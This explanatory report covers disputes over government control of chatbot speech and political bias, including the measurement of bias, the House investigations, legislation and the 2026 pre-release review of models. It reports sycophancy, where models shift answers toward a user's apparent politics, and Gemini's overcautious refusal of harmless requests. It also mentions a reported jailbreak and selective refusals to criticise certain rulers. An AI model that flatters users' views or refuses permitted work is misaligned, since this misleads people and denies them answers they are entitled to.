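# Government control of AI speech and political bias in chatbots: the claims, the measurements and the audits

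## What the dispute is about and how chatbots produce political answers

A chatbot is a program that answers written questions, including political ones, in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Each runs on a language model, a system trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. By early 2026 almost a billion people used general-purpose AI systems in their daily lives, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts.

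There are two disputes about chatbots' political answers. The first is over whether governments use the oversight of AI to control what chatbots may tell the public. Critics in several political camps hold that officials do this in the name of safety, security or fairness. The second is over whether chatbots' answers have a political lean, meaning a systematic tendency to favour one political side, and, if so, whether officials should do anything about it.

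In the United States, complaints about bias come from both political directions. President Trump said in July 2025 that "the American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025). A year later, Schaul noted fears among Democrats that Trump's order would tilt AI to the right (The Washington Post, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, 2026). Civil society groups, including Hickok's, argued in a warning to the White House that Grok is "neither objective nor neutral" and that the government's use of it therefore breaks the president's rule (Hickok, *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, 2026).

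That rule is also where the two disputes meet. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, lets federal agencies buy only language models that are truthful and that work as "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Its supporters see a remedy for bias, but a company that wants the contract now has to hold its model's answers about race, sex and politics to a standard that the government wrote. The drafters evidently saw this problem, since they added that the government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" on the private market, and confined the order to purchases. Better drafting can't remove the problem, because any rule against political bias is a rule about what a model may say, and some people may see that as speech control.

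### How one answer comes about

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes a useful test question, "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" Several decisions shape the answer a user gets, and different people make them at different times.

Developers first collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and adjust the mix of topics and sources. During pre-training, the model learns to predict text from this collection, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The resulting "base model" is not yet a chatbot. Given the tax question, it might continue with an opinion column, a forum quarrel or the next question in a school exam, because all of these follow such a sentence somewhere in its training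 text. How often it produces each kind of continuation depends on what the developers collected and removed.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into a chatbot that answers questions. Developers show the model examples of good replies, then have it produce many replies and reward the better ones. Commonly, people compare pairs of answers, such as two replies about taxing the wealthy, and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these ratings to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers, then adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The chatbot therefore drifts towards what the raters prefer, whether that is balance or answers they agree with. A company can also write down the traits it wants and reward answers that fit them, as Anthropic has done since early 2024. One of the traits it published in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) is to answer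 so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal."

Once a model is trained, the company places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's question in every conversation. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says it uses the system prompt on Claude.ai to give explicit instructions on political neutrality. The company has found that the system prompt can make a substantial difference to answers, though it does not work every time. Changing the prompt is the quickest way to change a chatbot's politics because it requires no retraining. The prompt can also be hard for outsiders to see. Anthropic publishes the one it uses on Claude.ai, whereas OpenAI instructs its models to keep the exact text of such messages private by default.

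OpenAI ranks the instructions a model receives, from highest priority to lowest: fixed rules, OpenAI's own system messages, instructions from outside developers who build products on the model, the user's requests, and defaults that anyone can override. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company promises never to use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to compromise objectivity on purpose. Outside developers have more freedom to make the model take a side. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the approved reply argues flatly against it. OpenAI concedes that the user may not know about the instruction. The same model could therefore give a balanced answer to the tax question in ChatGPT and a partisan one in another company's app.

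The user's own words also affect the answer, because language models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to fit answers to what the user seems to believe. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put political survey questions to six leading models and found that all six leaned left by default. When the same questions opened with "As a conservative Republican", the answers moved right of centre on the study's main measure. Two people who type the same question can also get different replies, because the model normally picks each word with some randomness from a range of likely ones.

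OpenAI's Model Spec includes a sample of how it would like the tax question answered. The reply gives a paragraph on the benefits (revenue for public services, fairness), then one on the costs (less investment, wealth moving abroad), and closes by calling the matter a balance between revenue, economic effects and social values. OpenAI offers this as balanced, and on the whole it is. A determined critic could still object that the benefits come first, and that the reply introduces them with "can" but the costs with the less confident "may". Once the crude cases of bias are gone, people argue over small choices like these.

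The model can also refuse to answer. Models learn what to refuse during post-training, and separate filters may also block a question or a reply. A refusal may not be neutral, even if it looks so. OpenAI calls refusal to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda", and illustrates the point with a question about the story of Tiananmen Square. The two bad answers it lists are a plain refusal and a pleasant description of the square's cultural importance that leaves out the 1989 massacre. The second is harder to catch, because a researcher who counts only refusals would mark it as an answer.

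### Three things people mean by "safety"

Much of the argument about safety as a cover for censorship is confused because the word has at least three meanings.

The narrowest is about physical and digital damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers such risks, including AI that helps criminals write malicious code or gives laboratory instructions for a biological weapon to a novice. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out the weapons risk. These safeguards restrict what a model may write, but they have almost no bearing on opinions, and no plausible version of them would affect answers to the question about taxing the wealthy.

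A broader use of the word covers discrimination and misinformation. OpenAI has a fairness rule under which a model should give the same mark to the same mathematical proof whether the student is called Mike or Maria. Anthropic forbids the use of Claude to spread misleading information about voting, and tests the rule with 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones. Few people object to either rule, but other cases are more disputed. Trump's order lists the "suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex" among the failings of AI, and blames it on diversity and inclusion efforts that their supporters would describe as preventing discrimination. Most of the American dispute concerns this broader meaning, under which protecting people from harm and taking a political side can look alike.

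Safety can also mean protecting the state, or whoever runs it. *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (Associated Press, 2026) reported a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta. Claude wrote a pamphlet critical of Trump or King Charles when asked, but declined when the target was Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. Such a pamphlet puts no one in physical danger, except perhaps its author. A government that wants this kind of protection will seldom ask for it by name and is more likely to cite "security" or "public order".

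An argument for safety in one of these senses does not support safety in another. The reasons a model should withhold instructions for making a pathogen do not justify withholding a pamphlet. Likewise, evidence that a state censors criticism does not show that tests for hacking ability are censorship.

### Four things people mean by "unbiased"

Anthropic says there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". Four standards are in use, and the same answer can meet some of them and fail others.

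**Equal treatment of mirrored prompts.** Mirrored prompts are two requests that differ only in political side, such as a request for an essay supporting higher taxes on the wealthy and a request for one opposing them. A model is unbiased by this standard if it writes both essays equally willingly, with equal detail and support. Anthropic tests Claude this way with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. A model that wrote three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The standard depends on the pairs being true mirrors, and they often aren't. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses five staff-written versions of each question, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. On immigration, the mild liberal version is about why conservatives oppose immigrants from the south, and the mild conservative one is about the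 biggest costs of an open border. These are different questions, so fair answers to them will not resemble each other.

**Closeness to public opinion.** Researchers ask a model survey questions and compare its answers with those of real respondents. Törnberg and Schimmel use the Wasserstein distance, which measures what share of the answers would have to move along the scale, and how far, for the two sets to match. In an invented example for the tax question, 60% of the public want higher taxes on the wealthy, 25% want no change and 15% want lower taxes, while a model's answers over many runs split 90%, 10% and 0%. The running totals differ by 0.30 after the first option and 0.15 after the second. Adding these and dividing by the two steps on the scale gives a distance of 0.225, where 0 means identical answers and 1 means opposite ends. Törnberg and Schimmel calculate the distance to Democratic-leaning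 and Republican-leaning respondents separately, which shows that the standard is ambiguous. A model could aim for the average citizen or for a point equally far from both parties' supporters, and these targets differ whenever the average citizen is nearer to one party.

**Agreement with the evidence.** Trump's order calls this "truth-seeking", and OpenAI asks for it on factual questions, where a model should give most weight to the positions with the strongest scientific support. An accurate model will disagree more often with a party that is wrong about a fact, so its answers need not fall midway between the parties. On the tax question, evidence can in principle settle how much money a given tax would raise but not whether the rich owe more than they now pay, and most political questions mix both kinds of question. Hickok's practical objection to the federal version is that language models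 reproduce patterns in their training text and have no mechanism for determining what is factual, so it is unclear how the government expects a model to judge the accuracy of an analysis.

Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair, and wants it to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise. The natural test is to show the same answer about taxes, for example, to people on the left and on the right and see whether both accept it. Anthropic's published scores instead come from a language model acting as the grader. Anthropic reported that human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time, while its own model and one of OpenAI's agreed 92% of the time. The machine graders were more consistent than people, but we can't infer from that how a conservative or a progressive reader would judge the answer.

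The claim that "the chatbot is biased" is neither clearly true nor clearly false until the speaker picks one of the four standards. It is harder to say whether one audit can satisfy all four.

### Three questions for any claim of government control

Claims that a government controls AI speech are based on anything from formal censorship laws to a senator's angry letter. The same three questions apply to each claim, whichever party or country is accused.

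*Did officials seek a change in lawful content?* A demand that a company block images of child abuse does not count, because the images are illegal anyway. The test should be whether the content would be lawful without the measure in dispute. Otherwise, a repressive state could make criticism of its ruler a crime, and its censorship of that criticism would not count. It also matters whether the officials objected to an opinion. Viewpoint discrimination is government treatment of speech that depends on the opinion it expresses. A rule that no chatbot answer may favour higher taxes is viewpoint discrimination, but a rule that every answer about taxes must give the date of its figures is not.

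A minister who calls a chatbot's answer about taxes stupid is only expressing an opinion, but the minister has leverage if he or she can also cancel a contract, open an investigation or keep a product off the market. Officials engage in informal pressure, also known as jawboning, when they use persuasion or threats, without a legal order, to try to change what a private company publishes. These cases are hard to judge because the threat may be implicit and the company may have reasons to exaggerate it or keep quiet about it.

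*Did outputs change as a result?* Accusers skip this question most often, and it is probably the hardest to answer. Answering it requires running the same prompts before and after, repeating each many times because answers vary, and ruling out other causes, since companies update their models all the time for commercial and technical reasons. A change in a company's written rules won't settle the question either. OpenAI, for example, describes its Model Spec as partly a target, up to about three months ahead of what its models do.

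In his order, Trump complains of a model that opposed "misgendering" a person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 includes nearly the same dilemma and requires the opposite answer, a plain "Yes". The resemblance alone doesn't show that the White House dictated the rule, since OpenAI could just as well have adopted it because users found the original answer ridiculous.

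The cause of the refusals that the Associated Press reported is unknown. Claude might decline to criticise Thailand's king because a government demanded it, because Anthropic was being cautious about foreign law, or because the training text contains little open criticism of the king. The user would see the same refusal in each case, but only the first would be government control in the sense of all three questions.

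## The argument that AI safety policy is a form of censorship

In a December 2024 report, *Censorship's Next Frontier*, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee accused the Biden administration of using AI safety policy to control speech. The committee's chairman, Jim Jordan of Ohio, also chaired a select subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government. Since 2023 the subcommittee had been investigating a similar charge, that the White House pressed Facebook, YouTube and Amazon to suppress lawful posts and books.

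They named two threats. The first is that governments could use AI to censor people. Software can read and remove posts far faster than human moderators, so a government could suppress an opinion at a scale that used to be impractical. The second is that chatbots could withhold or distort lawful answers because their developers gave in to pressure from officials. A country could have either problem without the other, so evidence of one does not show that the other exists.

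The argument that AI safety policy is censorship starts from the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging speech. The argument is that officials, who can't order a company to drop an opinion, instead ask it to do so through a framework, a pledge or a testing agreement that it is formally free to refuse. The company knows that these officials could also regulate it, so it agrees and adjusts its models. The public then gets filtered answers, although no official has issued an order that anyone could challenge in court. In *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* (2026), Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican who sat on the subcommittee, quotes its staff's claim that AI companies "raced to comply with the government's directives" and even let officials inspect new models before release.

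The staff's timeline of this pressure runs from 2021 to 2024. The main federal steps of those years were:

- In 2021 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, opened a grant programme on trust in online communication.
- In October 2022 the White House published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a non-binding document with a section on "algorithmic discrimination".
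- In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, which counts the management of "harmful bias" among the marks of a trustworthy system.
- In July 2023 seven companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models and to prioritise research on avoiding harmful bias. Nine more companies signed later.
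- In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government.
- In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the AI Safety Institute, a new office inside NIST, test major models before release.

### The science foundation grants

The NSF grants are the main evidence for the claim that AI is used to censor people. The agency gave 12 teams $750,000 each to work on tools against misinformation, and later gave six of them another $5 million each, for a total of $39 million. Katelynn Richardson, a reporter who had covered several of the projects for the Daily Caller News Foundation, described them in the House Judiciary Committee's *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government* (2024). Researchers in the University of Wisconsin system were building a dashboard to help journalists find misinformation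 on social media and see who was sharing it, with a special interest in "vaccine hesitancy" and "electoral skepticism". A company called Meedan was developing algorithms to scan millions of posts and match them to "misinformation narratives".

The most damaging evidence is what the researchers themselves wrote. In notes for a presentation to NSF, a University of Michigan team offered its tool, WiseDex, to platforms that wanted help "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship". Republican members also read out parts of an MIT proposal about groups that the researchers thought especially susceptible to misinformation, including rural people, military families and people who hold the Bible and the Constitution sacred. Norman Eisen, a Brookings Institution fellow who testified against the Republican case, said after what he called a quick review that much of the evidence showed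 legitimate sponsorship of research, and that the full documents would confirm this. He didn't explain the Michigan phrase, which is hard to interpret innocently.

NSF handled the attention badly. According to Richardson, emails obtained by the committee show the agency telling grant holders to stress the "pro-democracy" side of their work and considering whether to take project videos off YouTube. The committee subpoenaed NSF on the day of the hearing. Jordan's stated reason was that the agency had not handed over the most important records, according to the Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024). An NSF spokesperson said that the agency "does not engage in censorship" and has no part in content policies, according to the New York Post's *House panel demands records from agency overseeing Biden's AI plan*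 (2024).

Democrats on the House Science Committee, which oversees NSF, replied the next day. Their statement, *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee Targeting* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2024), called the investigation intimidation and reported that researchers, some of them students, had received death threats from online mobs. That is a serious complaint about the Judiciary Committee's conduct, but it doesn't answer the charge about the tools. John Garamendi, a California Democrat, came closer to answering it at the hearing, when he pointed out that a company facing false claims about its product would want research on how to respond.

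The evidence on the grants is mixed across the three questions that apply to any claim of government control. The tools targeted lawful speech, since it is legal to doubt a vaccine or an election. But a grant gives the government leverage over the researcher who wants it renewed, not over Facebook, which can ignore the finished tool. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, asked whether any post came down because of a grant. He was questioning Lee Fang, a journalist whom the majority had praised for his work on censorship. Fang would say only that the concern was there, and that "if there is evidence" of such use it would count as censorship. Issa answered that there clearly was, but gave no example. The Federalist's *After Trump's Election, Several NSF-Funded Censorship Tools Go Missing* (2025) reported that several of the tools had disappeared from the web by April 2025.

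Every project that Richardson described dealt with what people write online. A company could run the same kind of classifier on a chatbot's answers, but the grants are not evidence that anyone did.

### What officials asked of developers

The claim that chatbots are censored rests largely on the wording officials used. Hageman's article quotes the staff's examples, in which officials wanted companies to "advance equity", stop "algorithmic discrimination" and reduce "harmful and biased outputs". Some of these aims don't concern opinions. A hiring program that marks down applicants with foreign-sounding names has a harmful bias, and correcting it doesn't suppress anyone's view. Other passages do concern opinions. In 2024 NIST published a companion to its framework, covering generative AI (AI that writes text and makes images). Its list of twelve risks includes help with chemical and biological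 weapons alongside hateful content and threats to "information integrity". Most hateful speech and most false statements are lawful in the United States, so at least some of the change officials sought was to lawful content.

Greg Lukianoff, who runs the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, made a careful version of this complaint at the February 2024 hearing. He thought parts of Biden's order were good but objected to its assumption that hate speech should be regulated. He said that, in his long experience of campus disputes, vague rules of this kind end up catching tame and moderate speech. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, said at the same hearing that the White House was basically trying to ban AI. He was wrong, because the order required reports from developers but did not ban any models.

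It is harder to show that the government had leverage over the companies. The order required companies to report their test results but not to change their models' answers. The testing agreements gave the AI Safety Institute access to models but no veto over them. The 2023 commitments carried no penalty, but they were to last until regulation covered the same issues, so the companies that signed knew that laws might follow. A company might well sign to stay on good terms with its future regulator, but it might also sign because the promises were easy to keep. The staff quoted a Google employee who said external testing was the only commitment the company was not already meeting. If the employee was right, the promise about bias changed nothing at Google, which weakens the idea that companies raced to comply.

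The committee had better evidence about social media. The House Judiciary Committee's *Censorship Accountability Act* (2024), a report on an earlier bill, says two White House officials, Andy Slavitt and Rob Flaherty, passed demands to Facebook, YouTube and Amazon. Jordan read out an internal Amazon email in which an employee wondered whether the administration wanted books removed or was more worried about search results. These requests concerned particular content and went to individual companies, which left the companies far less freedom than a framework for a whole industry does. Eisen defended this kind of contact and said officials may lawfully tell AI companies their views on safety. The courts must decide when such advice becomes unlawful coercion.

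President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, which allows a rough check on whether federal policy made chatbots lean left. If the order and its companion documents had kept the models left-leaning, the lean would probably have weakened somewhat once those documents lost their force. But all six models in Törnberg and Schimmel's 2026 study still leaned left by default. This suggests that the lean has other sources, though the evidence is weak because developers may reuse old data and habits for years.

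### Google's Gemini images

In February 2024 Google gave Gemini the ability to make pictures of people. Users were soon sharing images of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms, and Google switched the feature off within three weeks. This was the kind of error conservatives had feared. Trump's 2025 order on federal AI purchases refers to a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures.

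The House staff wrote that federal pressure "may have" caused the failure, which is appropriately cautious but leaves the central claim unproved. Google gave a different explanation. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, then the senior vice president in charge of search and similar products, admitted that some images were inaccurate or offensive. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes the two causes he gave. Google had tuned the model to show a wide range of people but "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and the model had become "way more cautious" over time and refused harmless requests. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the tuning had a commercial purpose. Google wanted a tool that would "work well for everyone" around the world, and reasoned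 that a user who asks for football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity.

Google's account isn't conclusive, because a company has reasons not to blame its regulator in public, but it fits the rest of the evidence better. In 2018, during Trump's first term, Google was already telling developers in its published AI principles to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias. The federal documents also contain no request for false pictures of the 1940s. To show that the White House commitments led to the tuning, and not just that they "may have", the staff would need evidence such as an internal message in which a Google engineer gives them as the reason. Comparing Google's image generator with those of companies that had not signed the commitments would also help.

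### The search for documents

In March 2025, three months after his staff published their conclusions, Jordan sought messages of that kind. He wrote to 16 companies asking for all their documents and communications with the Biden administration about content moderation and suppression, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* described the letters as subpoenas covering the previous five years. The companies were the same 16 that had signed the White House commitments, and Elon Musk's xAI, which had not signed, did not receive a letter.

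Republicans have since made their case without visibly using anything the companies sent back. When Hageman argued for a new law in a June 2026 press release and again in her July article, her evidence about the Biden administration came from the committee's 2024 reports. She would presumably have used a damaging email from OpenAI or Google if she had one. Jordan's separate subpoenas about foreign regulators were more productive. The House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026) reports that technology companies have handed over thousands of internal documents and communications with the European Commission.

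The closest a company has come to admitting government pressure concerns YouTube videos. In September 2025 Google told Jordan in a letter that Biden officials had pressed it over pandemic content that broke none of its rules. It called the pressure "unacceptable and wrong" and said it had resisted, according to Lawfare. If that account is accurate, the pressure failed. Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, told YouTube's chief executive that the letter "reads like a coerced confession" and was inconsistent with the testimony of 20 employees of Alphabet, the parent company (Raskin, 2025). Each party thus accuses the other of pressuring the same company, and Alphabet had reasons to please whichever party held power.

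Democrats had rejected the wider investigation before the AI report came out. Jerrold Nadler of New York, then the committee's senior Democrat, wrote in a July 2024 dissent that more than 200 hours of testimony and nearly half a million pages of documents had produced no credible evidence of collusion with technology companies. He added that the Supreme Court had reached a similar conclusion in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the main lawsuit over the social media contacts. That overstates the ruling, because the Court found that the plaintiffs had not linked their injuries to the officials' actions, and did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. At the hearing on AI, most Democrats spent their time talking about Trump.

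### The argument outside the committee

Lukianoff, who places himself on the left, expects heavy regulation to leave only a handful of companies able to comply, even if no official threatens anyone. Their models would share the biases of the experts who built them, and the public would be left with a body of "official facts" and no competing source to check them against. He thinks the remedy is more competing models. The worry is reasonable, but it is a prediction about markets, and Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months, too short a time to test it.

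As evidence of existing bias, Lukianoff told the subcommittee that his group had asked ChatGPT for a poem on why each member was the best politician in the country, and that it refused only for Republicans, including Jordan and Dan Bishop of North Carolina. Stacey Plaskett, the panel's senior Democrat, then put into the record ChatGPT poems praising eleven Republican members, including Jordan and Bishop. Lukianoff replied that he had screenshots, and that the chatbot was inconsistent but "consistently favors one side over the other". Neither side repeated the request many times for each member and counted the refusals, which would settle whether ChatGPT refused more often for Republicans. Even a reliable count in Lukianoff's favour would be evidence of political lean, but not that a government caused it.

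Some of the argument's most influential supporters are investors. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, made a slippery-slope version of it in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He accepted that every country bans some content, such as incitement to violence, but argued that once a system for restricting content exists, officials and activists will push it to cover more. He urged readers not to "let the thought police suppress AI". NIST's list of twelve risks is the kind of thing he had in mind. Another investor, David Sacks, became Trump's adviser on AI. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2024) said he had criticized censorship on technology and AI platforms. The Senate Commerce Committee published a similar warning, comparing new AI agencies to the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, which it accuses of turning to censorship under Biden. One of its proposals is to make agencies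 disclose their communications with private companies, which would help to settle censorship claims against administrations of either party.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the argument about the AI Safety Institute when he renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, declaring that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He gave no example of the institute making a company change a model's answer. His charge also fits poorly with the House report, where the complaint was mostly about bias and misinformation. The renamed centre remained responsible for testing models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Government review of models before release was in dispute again in 2026, this time under Trump.

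The following month Trump's AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework. Removing these requests reduced the pressure on companies, so by the critics' standard it was a step away from censorship. But on the same day Trump signed his purchasing order, which set a federal standard of neutrality. At the February 2024 hearing, Lukianoff had predicted that Democrats would see the danger immediately "when it is a Republican Administration trying to do the same thing".

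### From argument to legislation

In March 2026 the White House made the argument in a formal request to Congress. The censorship section of its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress stop the federal government from coercing AI companies "to ban, compel, or alter content based on partisan or ideological agendas". It also recommends that Congress give Americans an effective way to seek redress when an agency tries to censor expression on an AI platform or dictate what the platform tells people. ZwillGen's *White House AI Policy Framework* (2026), a law firm's summary, points out that the document creates no legal obligations.

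The framework doesn't treat all safety policy as censorship. In it, the White House also asks Congress to require features that reduce the risk of self-harm and sexual exploitation on services that children are likely to use, and says national security agencies should understand what the most advanced models can do. The framework's weak point is the phrase "partisan or ideological agendas", because officials seldom describe their own demands that way. The Biden administration described its aims as fairness and safety, while the Trump administration says it wants neutrality and truth.

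One bill drafted in response shows how easily a law meant to protect free speech can end up regulating it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, writes in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* that her draft would ensure that AI platforms "promote viewpoint diversity". Someone in government would then have to decide which viewpoints a chatbot had left out, which is close to what the framework asks Congress to prevent.

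Hageman's Preventing AI Censorship Act follows the framework more closely. Her announcement, the Office of Rep. Harriet Hageman's *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026), gives its terms. Any American citizen whom the conduct injures could sue the responsible federal employee in federal court. The bill covers an employee who tries to "coerce, compel, direct, induce, or encourage" an AI company to do any of four things:

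- suppress, remove or alter a model's outputs because of viewpoint, ideology or religious belief
- change training data, model weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) or operating settings to filter expression by viewpoint
- deny a user access, or give a worse service, because of the user's views or party
- collect or disclose what users have typed, in order to monitor or punish lawful expression

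"Encourage" covers much more than the coercion that the White House asked Congress to stop. A NIST employee who advised developers to reduce hateful answers might face a lawsuit. A purchasing officer who followed Trump's own order and asked a company for a model free of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" might face one too, since that is also a request to change outputs for ideological reasons. A plaintiff would still have to show an injury, probably by showing that an answer changed because an official asked.

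The new bill may not let citizens sue the President. Hageman's office describes it as an extension of her First Amendment Accountability Act, which exempts the President and Vice President, according to Congress Docket's summary, *First Amendment Accountability Act* (2025). Nadler objected to the same exemption in the bill that the House committee approved in 2024, calling it an apparent attempt to protect Trump. If the new bill keeps the exemption, a citizen could sue an official who passed on a president's demand to an AI company, but not the president who made it.

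Hageman introduced the bill, H.R. 9279, on 11 June 2026. That month, LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) listed her as the only sponsor and showed that the House had referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee and that no text was yet on file. Also on 11 June, Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Justice Against Weaponized Bureaucratic Overreach to Networked Expression Act* (2026), or JAWBONE Act, a bill on government pressure over online speech.

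## Government review of AI models before release

Hageman's bill and the JAWBONE Act target officials who press a company to change what it publishes. In the month their sponsors introduced them, the Trump administration used stronger leverage by forcing one leading AI model off the market and holding back the launch of another. It was also setting up pre-release review, in which the government tests an AI model before the public can use it. The stated purpose of the review was to protect computer systems from AI-assisted hacking, and no one has shown that officials used it to change a political answer. Critics on the left and the right still object, because an official who can delay a model could also privately demand political changes to it.

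### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. AI executives had planned to attend a signing on 21 May, according to Newsday, but it didn't go ahead. Trump said at the time that he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. Under the earlier draft, the government would have asked for 90 days' access to advanced models. After the industry complained of overregulation, this was reduced to 30 days in the final version, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

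Much of the order concerns ordinary computer security, such as better protection for federal systems and a clearinghouse in which government and industry coordinate the repair of software flaws. Section 3 deals with AI models. The order's text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how good a model is at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence service, decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model", "frontier" being the industry's word for its most capable models. The director must first consult others, including White House advisers and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The order does not list any models or set a threshold of size or cost.

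Cyber ability is the order's only criterion for review, so a chatbot with a strong political lean but no hacking ability would not be covered.

For a developer that takes part, the process runs as follows:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold.
2. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality and intellectual property.
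3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which get the model early and can use it to strengthen their defences.
4. The developer releases the model to the public.

The 30 days run before release to the trusted partners, not before release to the public, and the order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves. A developer that gave the government access on 1 September could release the model to its partners by 1 October, and to the public a week or several months later.

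The order also does not say which office will examine a model during the 30 days. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the design of the framework, while NIST, which ran the earlier voluntary testing agreements, has only a consulting role. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a neutral guide for members of Congress, lists this kind of gap among the matters Congress might consider. It also warns that companies may face probing questions about how they designed and trained their models.

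Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Two limits on this statement soon mattered. It doesn't remove powers that agencies hold under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't use the order to sue the government for imposing such a requirement.

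### Fable and GPT-5.6

The order grew out of Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that its new model, Claude Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Anthropic later widened access to Mythos and another advanced model, Claude Fable. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to both models, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

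Export controls restrict foreign access to sensitive technology. In this case they barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using the models. According to *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026), Anthropic said that the rule was too complex to enforce and that it had no choice but to shut the models down. Americans therefore lost access to Fable too.

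The government's evidence is hard to assess from outside. According to Londoño, another private company had told officials about a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The government relied on verbal evidence and produced no report of an expert evaluation. Anthropic said that officials had helped to test the model and had assured the company that it was safe. The administration lifted the controls after private negotiations, and by mid-July the public could use Fable again, with new safeguards that limited what it could do and passed more requests to weaker models.

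OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead, it launched the model that day for a small group of trusted partners, saying that the government had requested this and that it had told officials who the partners were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, began the announcement with "Bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The delay lasted only twelve days, but during it OpenAI had a finished product it wanted to sell and was waiting for officials to agree.

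Meanwhile, the White House was pressing Meta to submit its models for voluntary review, as OpenAI and Google already did, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026). All of this happened before the framework in the June order existed, as the agencies had until 1 August to write it. Officials used an export law to stop Fable and only a request to delay GPT-5.6.

### The unpublished framework

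The framework could have replaced these improvised methods with known rules. Stan (2026) reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that the government was negotiating voluntary release standards with the companies in early July. Late that month it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model, how the review would run and whether companies could really decline, according to Hess (2026) in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*.

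On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was finished but didn't publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Officials also withheld the test metrics, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

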